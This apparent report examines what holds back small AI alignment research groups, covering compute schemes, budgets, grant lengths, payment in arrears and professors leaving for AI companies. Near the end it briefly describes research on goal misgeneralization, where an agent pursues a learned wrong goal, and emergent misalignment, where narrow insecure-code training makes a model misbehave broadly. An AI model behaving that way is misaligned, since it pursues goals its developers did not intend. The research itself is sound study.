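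Thinking Machines invites applications to its own scheme, so it has more influence over the topics. Some of the topics it suggests could produce results that reflect badly on its products. It wants researchers to estimate how much harm a motivated attacker could do with an open-weight model after release, and says negative results would be useful. But its first group of topics is about making models safer to release openly, which is already the company's strategy. A researcher who thinks open releases are a mistake could study the risks under this scheme, but might reasonably look elsewhere for support.

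Disclosure helps readers judge a result, though it doesn't change the incentives. The Center for AI Safety asks users of its cluster to acknowledge it in their papers and to state that the opinions are their own. A group with company credits can do the same and also say whether the company saw the paper before publication.

Researchers depend more on specific providers for models than for compute. If Voltage Park stopped giving away H100 hours, a researcher could use another provider's H100s, but only OpenAI can supply access to a closed OpenAI model, even to a group that pays the full price. Refusing credits would therefore only partly reduce this dependence. Repeating the main experiment on an open-weight model reduces it more, at least when the behaviour also occurs in that model.

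### Do these schemes lead to more research?

The schemes mostly report how much they have supported. NSF says that NAIRR has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, and that some of the work might otherwise have been difficult or impossible. NDIF claims on its website that more than 110 published papers have used either NDIF or NNsight. Researchers can also run NNsight on their own machines, so some of those papers may not have used the shared service. The Center for AI Safety's count of 109 papers is clearer, but it doesn't show how many of them would not have been written without the Center's support.

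As with the fellowships' alumni figures, it is unclear what these researchers would have done without the scheme. Some would have rented GPUs, found a co-author with a cluster or chosen a smaller model.

UKRI's Gateway route could provide much better evidence, because it sometimes chooses at random between applications in the same tier. Groups that won a draw should be similar on average to those that lost it, so a later difference in their output would probably come from the compute. Someone could also check whether the winners later studied larger models, which a count of papers wouldn't show.

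The comparison would have weaknesses. Losing groups can apply again, so many of them may get compute a few weeks later, and 10,000 GPU-hours may be too little to change a group's output noticeably. Few applicants will be studying alignment, so the result would mostly describe AI research in general. But UKRI already runs the draws for its own purposes. It would only need to record which applications were in each draw, and somebody could look up the applicants' papers two or three years later.

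## What holds small research groups back?

A small group here means one PI with a handful of students, or a few independent researchers who work together. A larger grant or a GPU allocation helps such a group, but its leader still has limited time, its best people may still leave, and doctorates still take just as long.

### A year's money and time

An assistant professor of computer science with four doctoral students at an American university may need grants to cover part of their own summer salary, because American universities often pay professors for only nine months. La Tercera's *Ken, Yoko y la IA* (2026), an opinion column in a Chilean newspaper, puts the salary for such a post at $100,000 to $140,000. At $120,000, two summer months cost about $27,000.

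The rest of the budget uses the stipend and expenses that Open Philanthropy paid its doctoral fellows, and gives each student one three-week project on eight H100s at the median advertised price. It sets overheads at 25% of staff costs, an option that the British research funder ARIA offers applicants in *Nature computes better*.

| Cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Stipends for four students | $160,000 |
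| Travel, equipment and other expenses | $40,000 |
| Two months of the PI's salary | $27,000 |
| Four three-week GPU projects | $57,000 |
| Overheads at 25% of staff costs | $47,000 |
| Total | $331,000 |

This leaves out tuition, which some universities also charge to grants. If the university instead charged 50% of all direct costs, the total would be $426,000.

The average project in Schmidt Sciences' 2025 programme received about $370,000, which would fund this group for 10 to 13 months. The AI Safety Fund awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, or at least $450,000 each on average. With either funder, a PI who wants to support four students through five-year doctorates has to win about five such grants in a row.

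Grant applications take time, and most fail. At the Alignment Project's success rates, the average applicant would need about 13 first-stage applications and 1.7 full ones to win one grant. If a first-stage application takes 10 hours and a full one takes 60, each grant would require about 230 hours of work on applications. A strong group will need fewer applications than average. The odds were no better for smaller sums. The AI Security Institute received over 300 applications for 20 systemic safety grants of up to £200,000.

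A PI who works 45 hours a week for 45 weeks has 2,025 hours a year. If two courses take 400 of them, committees and admissions 200, reviewing other people's papers 100, reports to funders 50, and winning one grant 230, about 23 hours a week remain. Supervising four students for three hours each takes 12, which leaves 11 for the PI's own reading, writing and experiments. Supervising eight would take 24, more than the PI has left. These hours are guesses, but they would have to be far off for a PI to easily make good use of a grant for four more students.

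### Nobody to maintain the code

A research engineer would do some of the work of fixing clusters and training code, which otherwise takes up part of students' doctorates. At an assistant professor's salary plus 25% overheads, an engineer would add $150,000, or 45%, to the budget. A column in La Tercera says that AI companies offer roughly twice an assistant professor's pay. Matching that pay would cost about $300,000 and nearly double the budget.

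A group of five may not have enough work for a full-time engineer. It might need one urgently for three weeks and then hardly at all for two months. So one student usually becomes the unofficial engineer and learns how everything works. When that student graduates, there is no colleague to take over, as there could be in a company, and the next student may spend weeks working out why the old scripts no longer run.

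### Short grants and late payment

Doctoral students need several years of funding, but alignment grants often last only months. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 4 to 6 months for projects the institute funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme overall. A grant can pay a doctoral student to work on the project, but not for a full four-year PhD. The institute also excludes training costs because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already. This exclusion is harder on groups moving into alignment from another subject than on established ones.

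Applicants at the institute's webinar pointed out that starting two weeks after signing would leave no time to recruit. The institute replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable or ask for a later start. Either could help, but a good postdoc may still not want to move to another city for a one-year job, particularly when the next round of funding is uncertain.

Payment terms cause a separate problem. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Under the original terms, described in the institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), a group was paid at the end of the project, after the institute approved a final report. Groups could ask for part payments earlier, but only case by case. Each of the two funding decisions could take up to 12 weeks.

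Three months after launching its Challenge Fund, the AI Security Institute responded to applicants' complaints. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced monthly payments in arrears to ease cash flow for smaller organisations. Groups spend first and claim afterwards. The revised terms in the institute's *Grants* tie each payment to a report on agreed milestones and allow one payment in advance in exceptional cases. They also cut the wait for the first decision to 2–4 weeks and for the second to 4 weeks.

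Suppose a group has a six-month grant of £180,000, spends £30,000 a month, and receives each payment a month after claiming it. The table shows the most it would have to cover from its own funds at any one time.

| Terms | Most the group must cover itself |
|---|---|
| Payment at the end | £180,000 |
| Monthly in arrears | £60,000 |
| Monthly in arrears, with a milestone two months late | £120,000 |
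| Monthly in arrears, with one month's costs in advance | £30,000 |

A university can easily cover a £60,000 shortfall for a month or two, but three independent researchers with a new nonprofit probably can't, and they still have to pay salaries on time. Milestones are most likely to be late when an experiment has gone wrong, which is when a group can least afford to lose its income. The Alignment Project pays on the same terms and checks applicants' financial viability, among other things. A group without reserves could therefore fail the check, or pass it and run out of cash during the project.

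Paying in arrears protects public money because the funder can stop paying if the work stops. But the institute could keep most of that protection while advancing one month's costs as a rule instead of an exception. In the example, this would halve the money the group has to find and put only £30,000 at risk. It is too late to change the Challenge Fund itself, which closed to applications on 1 August 2025, according to a procurement notice from the AI Security Institute (2025).

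### Five-year doctorates and fast-moving models

A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, will finish in 2027 and will have had to rewrite their first-year thesis plan several times. Changing direction is harder for a small group than for a company, because a company can move ten people to a new problem in a week, while a student needs a coherent thesis and a PI may have promised particular results to a funder.

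Peer review adds months to publication. NeurIPS takes papers in May, announces its decisions in September and meets in December. If NeurIPS rejects a paper and ICLR then accepts it, nearly a year passes between the first submission and the conference. By then, reviewers may want the experiments repeated on newer models, which takes more compute. Preprints let readers see the results at once, but a student who needs accepted papers to get a job still has to wait.

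Students can reduce the risk by choosing questions that will still matter when the model changes. A test that anyone can rerun on next year's models will stay useful longer than a list of one model's mistakes.

### Pay, and professors who leave

The best evidence on pay comes from a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau job records. *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (bb.lv, 2026) is the study team's own account of the work. The share of these researchers who worked in business rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

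The South Korean journalist 이 reports the study's pay figures in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*. Adjusted for inflation, the top 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. Top pay at universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew about fivefold. Most researchers could expect to gain much less by moving. Those who left universities for companies ended up earning 63% more than similar people who moved between universities, or about $76,000 more a year for someone on $120,000. They also published 65% fewer papers a year than similar academics.

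Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones, and about 70% of those who left were still working at companies five years later, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese technology article. Young professors tend to have small, new groups, so these departures may affect such groups heavily.

The study's data stop in 2021, before the current boom. Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites an earlier count by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of 211 AI faculty who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, about 14 a year. La Tercera's column counts at least 22 departures from well-known universities in part of 2026, but doesn't explain how it counted them. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) reports a tally by The Atlantic of more than 80 current and former professors at four AI companies. It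 also describes cancelled courses and fewer chances for students to work with leading researchers.

Departures may not be the main reason universities are short of AI professors. According to Inside Higher Ed, a CSET report disputed the claim that a distorted job market explains the shortage. A university that creates few new posts would be short of professors even if nobody left.

AI companies attract professors with research resources as well as money. According to 爱范儿's article, Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind because frontier safety research needed data, compute and a budget. Joey Gonzalez, also at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who go to AI companies on leave to stay there. He finds it very hard to give up a company's resources and return to students with little equipment, 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

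### What happened to the alignment groups

Sam Bowman's group at New York University is the clearest case in alignment. Bowman went on leave to Anthropic in summer 2022, while he was organising a new AI safety group at NYU. He kept advising research at NYU but took no new students. Foresight Institute's later profile, *Samuel Bowman*, describes the leave as long-term and lists him as leading the Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024.

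The group seems to have outlasted Bowman's active involvement, despite the 2024 closure mentioned earlier. In July 2026 NYU (2026) announced that the group had joined a Microsoft programme for outside safety testing, and still listed Bowman as one of its leaders, with He He and Mengye Ren. Some of its younger researchers had a second supervisor who stayed. Shi Feng, a postdoc whom Bowman and He advised together, is now an assistant professor at George Washington University. Another of He's former students works at Anthropic. One group isn't enough evidence of how students usually fare, but joint supervision is a simple precaution against a supervisor leaving, though a PI with no colleague in the same subject can't easily arrange it.

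Some researchers take on another job and keep their group. Jacob Steinhardt runs the nonprofit Transluce as well as a research group at Berkeley, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. His students may gain colleagues and engineers from the arrangement, but he has to divide his time between them and Transluce. David Krueger moved from Cambridge to the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, which educates the public about AI risks (Democracy Now!'s *David Krueger*). Under the Alignment Project's terms, a move like his would have ended any grant held through Cambridge, because the agreement is with the university.

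When a university loses a researcher to an AI company, alignment research can gain one. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that minutes after winning mathematics' most prestigious award in July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto said he was joining OpenAI's safety division. His departure doesn't reduce the number of alignment supervisors. The effect of Bowman's move is harder to judge, because he still works on alignment and can mentor at Anthropic but no longer trains doctoral students at NYU.

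### Do small teams have an advantage?

All this suggests that small groups are at a disadvantage, but their papers may be more likely than larger teams' papers to displace the work they build on. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and found that small teams' work tended to do this, while large teams' work tended to develop the work it built on.

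They measured this from later citations. If a paper opens a new direction, later authors should cite it without citing its references. If it develops an existing idea, they should cite both. For each paper, let A be the number of later papers that cite only it, B the number that cite both it and its references, and C the number that cite only its references. Then

disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

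The score runs from −1 to 1. A paper with A = 60, B = 20 and C = 120 scores 0.2, and swapping A and B would make it −0.2.

Wu and colleagues found that differences in topic and research design explained only a small part of the pattern. Most of it appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams.

Critics have found problems with the measure itself. A paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its references, which lowers its score regardless of its ideas. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that the link with team size was very small once they allowed for such effects, and turned positive for teams of eight or more. A paper also gets the maximum score of 1 if a database has lost its references, because B and C are then both zero. Holst and colleagues (2024) traced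 much of an apparent long-term fall in disruption to missing references.

The study also measures team size by the number of authors on a paper, which is a poor guide to the size of the research group. A PI with four students can publish a paper with eleven authors at six institutions. The study is therefore weak evidence for funding small groups, though it is better evidence that a field shouldn't put all its money into large projects.

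Small teams have produced important results in alignment. Koch co-led a project at the AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, that produced the first empirical demonstrations of what the team called failures of objective robustness. A related paper, *Goal Misgeneralization*, came out of work with Krueger's lab. In one of its experiments, described in *What is David Krueger working on?*, a simulated agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still navigated competently to the top right because it had learned the wrong goal.

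Owain Evans's small nonprofit, Truthful AI, led the 2025 paper that first described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it misbehave much more widely. That result needed a good idea and a modest experiment. We remember such results because they succeeded, so they aren't evidence of how often small groups fail.

### Far from the main centres

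Distance makes several of these problems worse. The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries and funded projects in eight. This may reflect the quality of the proposals rather than distance, since the institute accepts applicants of any nationality, but we can't tell without knowing how many people applied from each country.

Low salaries reduce only part of a group's costs, because cloud GPUs cost much the same everywhere. If pay in the example group were a quarter of the American level, the annual budget would fall from $331,000 to about $155,000, but compute's share would rise from 17% to 37%. Countries that offer free computing time mostly reserve it for their own researchers, so a group in a country with no such scheme has to pay the market price.

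Small, flexible grants would cover more of a group's budget in these lower-cost places. The Microsoft programme that NYU's group joined includes universities on six continents, and NYU received $25,000 in unrestricted funding. That is under 8% of the American budget but 16% of the cheaper one. For a remote group with no local mentor, regular calls with an alignment researcher might be worth more than the money.

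### Which remedies have worked?

The best evidence supports longer grants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long appointments and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. Their appointments also brought prestige and freedom to change direction, so length alone may not explain the result. These scientists were also already outstanding, and a new alignment PI is riskier to fund. A funder could start with two years and decide on renewal a year before the money ends, which would give students some warning either way.

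Shared engineers look promising, but they have little track record in alignment. Five groups that split one engineer's $150,000 would pay $30,000 each, less than a student's stipend. The benefit could be large, since Khandelwal and colleagues more than halved the length of one training run through better settings alone. The groups would need to agree in advance on who gets help first, because all five will want it in the week before a conference deadline.

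Pooled administration helps independent researchers most. The AI Security Institute can match them with a host organisation that receives and manages their grant. A host with reserves could also pay salaries while the group waits for grant payments made in arrears. Principal investigators already have a university finance office, so they would gain less unless someone also took over their reporting and budgeting.

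Joint posts let a professor draw a company salary without giving up students. Geoffrey Hinton kept his post at Toronto while working for Google, and three Oxford professors held joint posts with DeepMind from 2014, according to 이. DeepMind also gave Oxford millions of dollars in research funding. Professors disagree about whether such arrangements are still as common. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some had seen no change, while an NYU professor said companies now offer millions for full-time work.

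For students, the terms of a joint post matter more than the title. Bowman kept his title at NYU but took no new students. Before agreeing to a joint post or a long leave, a university could ask for a fixed number of days a week and a named co-supervisor for every student. A government institute may accept such terms more readily than a company that wants the person full-time.
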